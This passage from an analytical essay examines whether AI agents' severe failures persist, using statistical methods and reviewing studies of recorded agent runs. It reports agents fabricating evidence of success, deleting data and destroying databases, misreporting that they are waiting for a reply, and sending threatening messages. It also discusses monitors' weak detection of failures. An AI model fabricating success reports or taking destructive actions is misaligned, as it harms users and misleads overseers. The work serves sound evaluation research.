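The formula doesn't work for agent B because all 19 gaps have length 1, which makes the numerator and denominator zero. The method requires gaps between clusters, and B has only one cluster. The theory also assumes that the process behaves the same way over time, which is doubtful for an agent that works well for 80 turns and then collapses. For a small set of agent runs, it is more useful to divide the number of clusters by the number of severe turns, provided the evaluator states the minimum gap that separates clusters.

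### Finding a shift without a threshold

All of these statistics start from severe turns, so they miss agent C, whose loss goes from 0 to 40 halfway through each run and never reaches the severity threshold of 50. Statistics that use the losses themselves can detect this increase.

*Autocorrelation* measures whether nearby turns have similar losses. At a lag of one turn, it is

r₁ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

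The top sum covers each pair of consecutive turns and the bottom sum covers each turn. When consecutive losses tend to be on the same side of the mean, the products are positive and r₁ approaches 1. It is 0.97 for each of C's runs, 0.95 for B's bad run and −0.02 for each of A's. In agent D's bad run, the autocorrelation is −0.25 at a lag of one turn but 0.95 at a lag of two, so calculating more than one lag is worthwhile.

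However, reversing a run does not change its autocorrelation. An agent that struggled for 50 turns and then worked perfectly would have the same 0.97 as C. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent got worse, and when, needs a different method.

*Change-point detection* looks for the turn at which the typical loss changed. In its simplest form, the evaluator tries every way of splitting the run in two, calculates the mean loss on each side, and adds up the squared deviations from those means:

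Q(k) = Σ (xₜ − mean of turns 1 to k)² + Σ (xₜ − mean of turns k + 1 to n)²

The first sum covers turns 1 to k and the second covers the rest. The best split has the smallest Q. For agent C, the total without a split is 40,000. Splitting after turn 40 reduces it to about 13,300, and splitting after turn 50 reduces it to 0. The method therefore puts the change at turn 51, where the mean loss rose from 0 to 40. In B's bad run, it puts the change at turn 81. If A's two severe turns in a run are turns 30 and 70, the best split reduces the total by less than 1%.

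Real losses would be noisier. If C's losses varied around 0 and 40 with a standard deviation of 10, the right split would still remove about 80% of the total. But even in pure noise, some split always fits better than none, because the method picks the best of 99 candidates. The evaluator can check whether an improvement is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the run's turns many times and repeating the search on each shuffled version.

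The method also fits gradual decline poorly, because it assumes the mean jumps once and then stays level. A run that gets worse and later recovers needs two splits. If the best split comes two turns before the end, too little data follows it to distinguish a lasting change from a brief slip.

### Meltdown Onset Point

Scoring every turn takes work, so some researchers look for signs of collapse in the record of tools an agent used. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, define a *Meltdown Onset Point* calculated from only the name of the tool in each call. They tested it in 23,392 runs of ten openly available models, most of them well behind the current best.

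The measure uses *entropy*, which is low when an agent keeps calling the same tool and high when its calls are spread over many tools. If pᵢ is the share of recent calls that went to tool i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a window of five calls, H is 0 if all five went to one tool and 2.32 if they went to five different tools. The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step where H exceeds a set level and has risen by more than a set amount since the previous window. Khanal and colleagues set the level at 1.711 and the amount at 0, so any rise is enough.

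H exceeds 1.711 only if the agent used at least four different tools in the window. It is 1.92 with four tools, one of them used twice, and at most 1.52 with three. The measure may therefore detect an agent that is switching aimlessly between tools, but it will also flag one that reads a file, searches the web, edits the file and runs the tests. Because the required rise is 0, any increase meets the second condition, which therefore does little to separate a sudden spike from ordinary variation.

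The measure also misses loops. Khanal and colleagues describe meltdown as including repeated calls to the same tool, and suggest that such spirals push entropy above the limit. By their formula, repetition lowers entropy, and a long loop over one tool brings it to 0. If agent B's 20 severe turns were 20 deletions with the same command tool, the measure would not register them. (The experiment had a separate check that stopped a run when the agent repeated an identical call three times within six steps.)

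This may explain the paper's most surprising result. On the longest tasks, the measure flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5 as meltdowns. These two models completed more of their subtasks than any of the others. Seven of the ten models had no flagged runs. Khanal and colleagues conclude that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral. A simpler possibility is that stronger models use a wider variety of tools. Comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged runs by the same model would help decide between these explanations.

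Even an accurate Meltdown Onset Point would not show whether a failure persists, because it marks where trouble starts and no matching measure marks where it ends.

### Time to the first failure

Survival curves, which medical researchers use to show how long patients live after treatment, have the same limitation. For agents, the curve usually shows the share of runs that have had no failure by each turn. B's curve stays at 100% until turn 81, then drops to 90% and remains there.

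The standard method, the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, can handle runs that end early. At each turn where a failure occurs, the evaluator divides the number of first failures by the number of runs still going without one, and multiplies the curve by one minus the result:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that first fail at the i-th failure time, and nᵢ is the number still at risk. Suppose three of B's clean runs had finished their tasks at turn 50. Only seven runs would then still be at risk at turn 81, so the curve would fall to 6/7, or 86%. The method doesn't assume that the three short runs would have stayed clean for another 50 turns.

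*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* drew these curves for 84,540 runs across eight families of models. In each run, an agent had up to 20 steps, and at each step it could wait for a reward or claim it immediately. Claiming it counted as the failure and ended the run. The curves can show when agents gave in and which conditions made this more likely, but there was no later behaviour to observe.

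A curve of time to first failure leaves out everything after that failure, even if the run continues. B's curve would be the same if the agent had recovered at turn 82. To study recovery, the evaluator has to measure time from the start of each failure episode and treat the return to ordinary behaviour as the event being timed.

Censoring then matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has five episodes. Four end in recovery, after 1, 1, 3 and 10 turns, and the fifth is still going after 4 turns when the run stops. The estimated share of episodes that last more than 4 turns depends on how the fifth is counted.

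| Treatment of the unfinished episode | Estimated share lasting more than 4 turns |
|---|---|
| Count it as a recovery after 4 turns | 20% |
| Leave it out | 25% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 40% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the fifth episode as lasting at least 4 turns, without guessing when it would have ended. It assumes that unfinished episodes are otherwise like the rest. If an operator stops a run because the agent looks hopeless, that assumption fails, and even 40% may be too low.

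### Recovery windows

A simpler solution is to give the agent a fixed number of turns to recover. Chen, Fang and colleagues did this in *GTAGym* (2026), a test of agents on tasks from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They examined 900 runs by six models and found 565 with a first error that they could locate and categorise. These errors were ordinary mistakes, such as steering onto a verge, and not necessarily severe.

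An agent counted as having recovered from an error if, within the next ten decisions, it completed the task or made renewed progress on two consecutive decisions. Agents recovered from 179 of the 565 errors, or 31.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra recovered from 65.7% of its errors and GPT-6.1-Sol from 49.3%, while the other four models recovered from 22% to 26%.

The remaining 386 cases include agents that failed to recover in ten decisions, agents that had already failed irreversibly, runs that ended too early to tell, and cases with unclear video evidence. Chen and colleagues counted all of these as not recovered. The rule is easy to apply and can't overstate recovery by dropping difficult cases, but it counts cases with unknown outcomes as failures to recover.

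If, hypothetically, 50 of the 386 cases were cut short or unclear, leaving them out would raise the recovery rate to 34.8%, and counting all of them as recoveries would raise it to 40.5%. Reporting the number of unresolved cases would let readers work out this range. It would also distinguish B's full bad run, in which the agent had ten more turns after turn 81 and didn't recover, from one that an operator stopped at turn 85, in which it would have had only four.

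The length of the window matters too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chance of success at each point in 60 coding runs by having an agent continue from there many times. The point of no return came a median of 19 steps after the most damaging step, and at least 38 steps after it in a quarter of runs. A ten-turn window would therefore often end while the task could still be saved. In some runs, the chance of success fell gradually rather than all at once.

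Repeated continuations also reduce the problem of censoring, because they show what could have happened next, which a single recording can't. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody saw the agent recover from the error.

A short window can also overcount recoveries. In *GTAGym*, two good decisions count as a recovery, even if the agent goes wrong again on the third. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to solve the task, but their rule doesn't show whether the dangerous behaviour stopped. To measure that, an evaluator could require, say, ten consecutive turns without a severe failure, and list runs that end sooner as unresolved.

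### Few failures, short runs

Severe failures are rare, so most tests will produce only a handful of episodes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of continuing to fail after each severe turn. If the evaluator sees three episodes, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three last a single turn, which would make the agent look as if it always recovers immediately.

Agent A never had two severe turns in a row in 20 opportunities, but the 95% upper bound on the chance of one severe turn following another is still 14%, which would be a stickiness ratio of almost 7. Failing to reject independence is therefore weak evidence that failures are isolated.

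Campbell shows how much data such tests need, even for a simple count. If a bank understates its risk so that breaches occur on 3% of days instead of 1%, Kupiec's test has only a 65% chance of detecting the problem with one year of daily data, and about a 90% chance with two. Lopez adds that the cut-off of 3.84 may be wrong in small samples, so he simulated how often accurate models would fail. Shuffling the turns within each run serves the same purpose for agents.

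Short sequences also bias the estimated chance of a severe turn after a severe one. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) demonstrated the problem with coin flips in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* Three flips of a fair coin can produce eight equally likely sequences. In two of them, no flip follows a head. In the other six, the share of flips after a head that are also heads averages 5/12, or about 42%, even though the chance of heads on each flip is 50%.

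| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The bias arises because the average weights every sequence equally, however many flips it contributes. Adding up the counts first gives 4 heads in 8 flips, the correct 50%.

The same thing happens when an evaluator averages transition probabilities calculated separately for each run. In a run of 100 turns with two severe turns in random order, the expected chance of a severe turn after a severe one is 1/99, or about 1%, half the tail fraction of 2%. An agent with independent failures would therefore appear to recover more reliably than it does, and mild persistence could go unnoticed. Pooling the pair counts before dividing largely removes this bias when there are many runs, but it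 mixes runs with different failure rates. Comparing each run with shuffled versions of itself avoids both problems, because they have the same number of severe turns and the same bias.

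## Do severe failures in recorded runs come alone or persist?

Researchers have labelled thousands of recorded runs step by step, which makes it possible to look for persistence in real agents. Mistakes cluster in these runs, but agents also correct many of them within a few steps. Nearly all of the labels mark ordinary mistakes, such as a command that fails or a click in the wrong field, so there is much less evidence about severe failures.

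### Mistakes come in short bursts

Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, which they call computer use, 565 on software engineering and 102 on scientific data analysis. They count a step as wrong if it changes something instead of only reading, is a mistake given what the agent knew at the time, and leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on which step it was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). In the software engineering and computer use runs, every later step has a label too.

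| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Stickiness ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Average unbroken stretch of wrong steps | about 1.7 | about 2.4 |

The last row follows from the second. After a wrong step, a software-engineering agent's next step is correct 59.6% of the time, so a stretch of wrong steps lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7, steps on average. The average stretch is this short even though the stickiness ratio is almost 14.

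These stretches understate how long problems last. A step that only reads a file can't be wrong under the definition, so an agent that alternates bad edits with file reads produces a series of one-step stretches, much like agent D. Computer-use runs with any wrong steps have 7.5 of them on average, in about three separate stretches. The average for software engineering runs is 2.8, in one or two stretches.

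On the other hand, pooling the runs exaggerates the clustering. More than half of the runs have no wrong steps, and their many correct steps lower the measured chance of a mistake after a correct step. The published totals allow a rough correction, assuming flawed runs are about as long as the others. Wrong steps would then make up about 24% of the steps in flawed runs in computer use and 9% in software engineering. If mistakes fell at random within these runs, a wrong step would follow another about 24% and 9% of the time, well below the observed 58.1% and 40.4%. The stickiness ratio within flawed runs would be roughly 4 for computer use and 6 for software engineering. This estimate still treats all flawed runs as equally prone to error, and allowing for their differences would probably lower the ratio further.

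### Failing without a wrong step

Many failed runs contain no mistake that an annotator could point to.

| | Solved the task | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong step | 343 runs | about 780 runs |
| No wrong step | about 810 runs | 588 runs |

The 588 runs in the bottom right corner make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as diffuse failures that build up over several weak decisions. They are the closest real counterpart to agent C, whose losses never reached the severity threshold. Statistics about what follows a wrong step cannot include these runs.

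The labels also show that a correct step is weak evidence of recovery. In about 84% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step was correct. An evaluator who counted any return to correct steps as a recovery would conclude that most of the failed runs with mistakes had recovered.

### What counts as a recovery

Agents recovered from a first mistake in 30.5% of runs by Rahman and colleagues' stricter measure, which requires the agent to solve the task. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because a software-engineering agent can detect a mistake from a failing test and confirm the repair from a passing one, while command-line tasks often provide neither signal.

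Noticing the mistake seems to have mattered less. In their reasoning, software-engineering agents overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, yet most of these agents solved the task. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but still failed. Within each field, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at almost the same rate as those that didn't.

Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover from a mistake, never notices it and keeps going. These three parts occurred in 69.5%, 38.5% and 72.6% of runs with a mistake. All three occurred together in only 13.7% of those runs, or about one in seven, which is less than the roughly 19% expected if they were independent.

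Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful picture in *When to Intervene?*. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label, though they could see the models' answers.

This study counts an error as over when the problem it caused is gone, whether or not the agent later completes the task. For example, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and soon reopened the airline's site to continue the search. By this definition, agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 51.7%.

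Among runs with errors, the study found that the agent completed its task in 60.0% of those where it recovered from every error, 20.6% where it recovered from none and 18.0% where it recovered from only some. The partial-recovery group probably contains harder tasks, because a run must have at least two errors to be in it, while a run in either of the other groups may have had just one. Its low completion rate therefore doesn't mean that fixing some errors is useless.

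These completion rates make it possible to apply the stricter definition to the same runs. Duan and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but they report that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of errors in completed runs and 37.8% in the others. If the partial group fixed about half of its errors, these averages fit the completion rates only if about 36% of the runs with errors completed their tasks. (Assuming 40% or 60% instead of half barely changes the result.)

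| | What counts as recovery | Share that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The problem is gone | 51.7% of errors |
| The same runs, stricter definition | The agent completes the task | about 36% of runs with errors |
| Rahman and colleagues | The agent solves the task | 30.5% of runs with a wrong step |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from the definition. The studies also count different errors. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it leads away from any solution, while Duan and colleagues also include minor trouble, such as switching back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new.

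Recovery also depends on the model. On the same set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. GPT-5 recovered from only 32.8% on web tasks, but both the tasks and the agent program were different, so the reason for its lower rate is unclear.

### How quickly agents recover

When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly. Duan and colleagues report a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

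These medians exclude errors still unresolved when the run ended. On desktop tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors. If every unresolved error would have lasted longer than every resolved one, the median over all 1,202 would fall among the slowest tenth of recoveries, far beyond two steps. On web tasks, agents recovered from fewer than half of the errors, so the median over all errors can't be determined from the recordings. Errors seem to fall into two groups, those that agents fix almost immediately and those that they don't fix within the run.

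An agent can also recover quickly from an error and then repeat it. When an error came back after a recovery, Duan and colleagues counted it as a new one. They paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, and in 200 of the 613 pairs both errors were of the same type. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the same-type pairs and 47.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that agents learn from the first recovery, though some types of error may just be easier to fix. In either case, an agent that keeps making the same mistake and always recovers resembles agent A.

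### Errors that are never undone

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that an agent "rarely recovers" after its first error. It describes errors as absorbing states, meaning states that a process never leaves. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several small open models, all far behind the current best.

The agents worked on four artificial tasks: tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, applying a sequence of edits to a short text, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. The tasks ranged from 2 to 32 steps, and a program checked the final answer.

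Success fell steeply as the tasks grew longer. On the chain task, seven of the nine models solved every two-step version, but none solved more than a third of the sixteen-step versions. All the reported success rates on this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each model and length, so each rate is rough.

But Mittal gives no recovery rate. The main evidence is that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets the drop as a rising risk of error during a run. But accuracy would also fall at a constant risk if errors were never undone, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong. It would also fall if the risk rose and agents corrected some of their errors, so the decline is compatible with permanent errors but doesn't establish them.

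The tasks also make recovery difficult. In the text-editing task, one wrong edit makes the final answer wrong even if the agent applies all the remaining edits perfectly. Under the definitions used for agents A and B, that would be an isolated failure with permanent consequences. An agent repairing software can rerun a test and revise its work, but Mittal describes no comparable check in these tasks.

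The paper's projections also have a problem. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step, models each step as succeeding independently, and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps. Under that model, the rate would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The 42% figure may be an average of separate curves for different models and tasks, but 0.61 is still not a reliable basis for predicting how long an agent will run before it fails.

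### When it becomes too late

*Failure as a Process* examines how mistakes that are fixable at first can become unfixable. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models and three agent programs. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

Half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7. Half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign came at a median of about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Within the same run, the median time between the decisive error and the point beyond recovery was one step, although the two medians are five steps apart, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The agent had no time to fix its mistake after 39% of decisive errors, but it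 had more than ten steps in 239 runs.

At step 2 of one run, a command to enter a project's directory failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The annotators judged the run beyond recovery by step 6, but nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. Every step in between was sensible given the false assumption.

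The one-step median window covers only mistakes that led to failure, because the annotators chose each decisive error in hindsight. It excludes mistakes that agents overcame, so it doesn't show that mistakes are almost always fatal. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Agents in successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible.

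The agents that failed rarely stopped once they could no longer recover. The study sorted the part of each failed run after that point by what the agent mostly did.

| Main behaviour after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 2 |
| Tried to fix the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
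| Fabricated evidence of success | 15% | 8 |

This is a form of persistence, though most of it is wasted effort that harms nobody. The study may also miss some of the longest failures, because the researchers excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally, including any in which an agent repeated one mistake until its time ran out.

These results support Rahman and colleagues' finding that mistakes often persist to the end of a run, but they don't independently confirm it. Both studies drew on the same public collection of recorded runs, which supplied 71.4% of the runs in *Failure as a Process*, so they probably share many runs.

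### Telling the two apart at the time

An operator who sees agent A or B have its first severe turn would want to know whether the agent will recover. Two of these studies tested whether software can predict recovery from the run so far.

Duan and colleagues trained a system on past errors and their outcomes. Given the task, the step with the error and up to four steps before it, the system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent wouldn't fix, depending on the agent's model. A language model given the same information without this training identified 44% to 57%.

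That system is given the error's location, which makes its job much easier. The monitor in *Failure as a Process*, a language model that read only the beginning of a run, had to find the error itself. It flagged 28.8% of the cases in which the run was already beyond recovery when it had the task's requirements, and 18.2% when it had only the task's name. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but at best it flagged only 8.7% of failures while the agent could still have recovered. For now, an operator who needs to distinguish an isolated failure from a persistent one will usually have to wait for the next few turns.

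### Collapses that averages hide

Some of the clearest records of lasting failure come from Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simple resource-management tasks. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 by choosing how much to add to each. In another, it had to split at most ten units per step between two goals and keep their totals balanced. The table shows four of the example runs they published.

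| Model and task | Lasting failure begins | What happened by step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two quantities | Step 42 | One quantity was 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two quantities | Step 31 | One quantity was 10,978 above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two goals | Step 11 | The first goal had received all ten units for 90 steps |
| GPT-4o mini, two goals | Step 6 | The second goal had received all ten units for 95 steps |

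Such failures were hard to see in plots of averages partly because they affected different objectives. In the last two rows, one model gave everything to the first objective and the other gave everything to the second, so from step 11 onwards their average is five units for each objective, which looks like perfect balance. Researchers wouldn't normally average two different models, but two runs by the same model could cancel out in the same way.

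Averaging across runs can also hide the start of a failure. If one quantity is 50 above its target in one run and exactly on target in nine others, the average is only 5 above. In contrast, the run that ended 10,978 above its target would dominate the average even if the other nine went well.

That run also shows that persistence depends on what the evaluator scores. The model kept adding larger and larger amounts to the second quantity, but it correctly added nothing at steps 43 and 46. Scoring the model's choices would therefore show several failure episodes separated by brief recoveries, while scoring the quantity's distance from its target would show one unbroken episode. The model could not reduce the quantity, which drifted down by only about one unit per step on average. At step 46 the quantity was 948 above its target, so it would have stayed far too high for the remaining 54 steps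 even if the model had made no further mistakes.

The researchers chose the printed excerpts to illustrate the patterns and reported no overall scores, so the paper doesn't show what share of runs collapsed, even for these two old models. Some runs went well throughout, and both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. The researchers suggest several causes, including that models tend to copy their own recent actions, but didn't test them.

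Pihlakas and Kuriakose also cite similar observations by Backlund and Petersson (2025), who found that language models lose coherence on long-running tasks and may send increasingly threatening messages when things go badly.

### Recordings that stop too soon

Even a very large set of runs can contain no information about whether failures persist. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* includes 84,540 runs, more than all the other studies here combined, but a run ended as soon as the agent failed by claiming its reward early.

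An agent that gave in once but would have waited every time after that looks the same in the record as one that would have given in every time. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to let the run continue after the agent gave in and offer it the choice again.

### What the recordings say about severe failures

The error rates above come mostly from mistakes that waste time or prevent the agent from finishing its task. Catastrophic failures may behave differently, and the best data on this are the 65 unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' safety audit. These included 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. The full set of runs has about 75,000 steps, which works out to less than one unsafe action per thousand steps.

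Annotators had labelled 54% of these actions as correct steps. The labels reflect whether a step helps to solve the task, and deleting someone's experiment may help by freeing disk space that the agent needs. The chance of one wrong step following another therefore leaves out most of the unsafe actions, so we can't use it to estimate the chance of one severe failure following another.

The audit doesn't give those chances either. Rahman and colleagues don't report how many runs the 65 actions came from or how many occurred close together. A language model also made the final judgment on each action, and the verdicts were less stable here than elsewhere. The number of solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action was 3 with one judge model and 14 with the other.

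Fabricated results provide some evidence that a serious failure can last. According to *Failure as a Process*, agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. In 15% of failed runs, fabrication was the agent's main behaviour from that point on, with a median of eight steps left. But the study classified the rest of each run as a whole and didn't measure unbroken stretches of fabrication. It also doesn't report how much harm the false reports would have done.

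Severe failures could plausibly persist either more or less than ordinary ones. A deletion may take only one command, after which nothing is left to delete, while a false report can require further false reports to support it. Agents often recover from ordinary mistakes because a test fails or a command returns an error, but a command that deletes the wrong directory can finish without an error, so the agent has no reason to change what it is doing.

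By the zero-event formula, an evaluator would need to observe 59 independent severe failures, all of them isolated, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of severe failures persist. At the rate in Rahman and colleagues' audit, and if every unsafe action were a separate failure, collecting 59 would take about 2,300 runs, nearly as many as their whole study contains.

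## Does clustering mean that one failure causes the next?

Rahman and colleagues conclude from their stickiness ratios of 11 to 14 that one wrong step makes the next much more likely to be wrong. They may be right, but the ratios would also be high if some runs were worse than others from the start, if the damage from one mistake stayed in the environment, or if graders became stricter after seeing a failure.

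An operator needs to know which explanation is correct because the remedies differ. If an agent makes more mistakes because it sees a record of its earlier ones, clearing that record should help. But that won't help if the failures come from a deleted file or a hard task.

### Some runs are worse from start to finish

Suppose an agent makes ten runs of 100 turns. Nine runs have no severe turns. In the tenth, every turn has a 20% chance of being severe, independently of the others. The average pair counts are

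| First turn and next turn | Nine clean runs | Bad run | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, then ordinary | 891 | 63.4 | 954.4 |
| Ordinary, then severe | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Severe, then ordinary | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Severe, then severe | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the pooled column, 20% of turns that follow a severe turn are severe, compared with 1.6% of turns that follow an ordinary one. The stickiness ratio is therefore about 12, even though the previous turn makes no difference within any run. Christoffersen's test statistic for these counts is 12.5, far above the cut-off of 3.84, so the test would reject independence. This happens because a severe turn is a sign that we are looking at the bad run, where severe turns are common.

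More generally, suppose each run has its own fixed failure rate p and its turns are independent. Pooling runs of equal length then gives

P(severe after severe) = (average of p²) / (average of p)

P(severe after ordinary) = (average of p − average of p²) / (1 − average of p)

With the right mix of failure rates, these formulas can produce any two percentages, as long as a severe turn is more likely after a severe turn than after any other turn. Suppose 53% of runs have no wrong steps, 34% go wrong on 6% of their steps, and 13% go wrong on 70% of their steps, with the wrong steps occurring at random within each run. The chance of a wrong step would then be 58.3% after a wrong step and 5.2% after a correct one. Rahman and colleagues measured 58.1% and 5.3% for computer use.

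These rates are invented to fit the two published percentages. An agent that goes wrong at random on 70% of its steps isn't very plausible, but the percentages can't rule it out. Leaving out the runs without mistakes, as in the earlier estimate, removes only part of the problem, because runs with mistakes also differ from one another.

Differences between tasks can be large in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of methods that predict whether an agent will fail. The methods appeared accurate, but almost all of the comparisons behind that result were between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the methods could barely distinguish attempts that would fail from attempts at the same task that would succeed.

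### Comparing each run with itself

An evaluator can control for differences between runs by shuffling the turns within each run and comparing how often two severe turns are adjacent before and after. If k of a run's n turns are severe, the average number of such pairs after shuffling is k(k − 1)/n. With 20 severe turns in 100, that is 3.8 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The bad run in the example above averages 4.0 pairs, which is close to the shuffled average. Agent B's bad run has 19 pairs, and only 81 of about 5 × 10²⁰ possible arrangements have that many.

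A run with only one severe turn adds nothing to this comparison, because it has no pairs of severe turns in any order. If severe failures are rare, most affected runs may have only one, so even a test with hundreds of runs could reveal little about persistence.

Shuffling also can't show why agent B's severe turns occurred together. Perhaps a password expired at turn 81 and B responded badly to every refused request after that. Perhaps the last fifth of the task was much harder than the rest. In both cases the severe turns share a cause, and none of them causes the next.

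Repeated attempts at the same task can help identify a hard stretch. If other runs also go wrong around turn 81, even when nothing went wrong earlier, the task is more likely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues cite a study that compared repeated runs on Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents. With the model and task held constant, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave the standard path if the previous call had left it. The task's overall difficulty can't explain this difference. But leaving the standard path isn't always a mistake, and an agent that takes another valid route will still be on it one call later.

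### When the damage outlasts the mistake

The environment can also keep a failure going after the agent has stopped making mistakes. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simplest task of keeping a quantity near a target, the level changes on each turn according to

new level = old level + amount the agent adds + random drift

The agent can add to the level but can't subtract from it. The drift is a whole number from −5 to 3, with each value equally likely, so it averages −1. When the level is more than 10 above the target, the agent loses 10 points for every unit above the target.

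Suppose one bad action takes the level to 50 above the target. Even if the agent makes no further mistakes and adds nothing, the level needs about 40 turns to drift back to 10 above. If it fell by exactly 1 per turn, the agent would get a penalty at every level from 50 down to 11, for a total of 12,200 points, of which only 500 come from the turn with the mistake. With random drift, the wait has a standard deviation of about 16 turns, so it could easily take 25 turns or 60.

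An evaluator who used these penalties as the loss, with a threshold low enough to include all of them, would record a failure episode of about 40 turns. This episode reflects a lasting bad state rather than lasting bad behaviour, since an evaluator who scored the agent's choices would record only one bad turn.

One recorded GPT-4o mini run contains both. In this version of the task, the model had to control two quantities, and the second was already far too high.

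| Steps | Amount added to the second quantity | Level above target |
|---|---|---|
| 62 to 66 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | Fell from 48 to 31 |
| 67 to 71 | 5 on every step | Rose from 32 to 40 |
| 96 to 100 | 5 on every step | Rose from 111 to 131 |

From step 62 to step 66, the model did almost exactly what it should have done. At step 67 it began adding to the quantity again, although the level was still more than 20 units too high.

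An evaluator can separate bad states from bad behaviour by scoring each turn twice, once for the state of the environment and once for how the action compares with the best one available at that point. Rahman and colleagues' labels are closer to action scores, because annotators judged the agent's decisions and not the environment's responses. Lasting damage to the environment therefore shouldn't raise their stickiness ratios directly, but it could raise them indirectly by making the right action harder to find.

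A bad state can be permanent, like the deleted experiment in the disk-space example, or it can be a false belief. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if the message had gone to the right person. Restoring the agent's earlier memory would have removed the false belief but left the account renamed.

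Repairing the environment partway through a run shows how much earlier damage contributes to later failures. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind from ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in a series, 318 were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code.

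This is good evidence that damage carries over, because the researchers changed the code and kept the bug the same. But inherited damage may not have caused all 318 failures, because an agent with an even chance of fixing a bug will often succeed on one attempt and fail on another without any damage.

### When the grader remembers

Suppose that each turn an agent takes has a 2% chance of being plainly severe and a 10% chance of being borderline, regardless of earlier turns. A grader normally passes borderline turns, but right after marking a turn severe, it marks a borderline turn severe half the time. The chance of a severe mark is then 2% after a turn that passed and 7% after one marked severe. The stickiness ratio is 3.5, although the agent's failures are independent. Shuffling the turns wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader's marks really are clustered.

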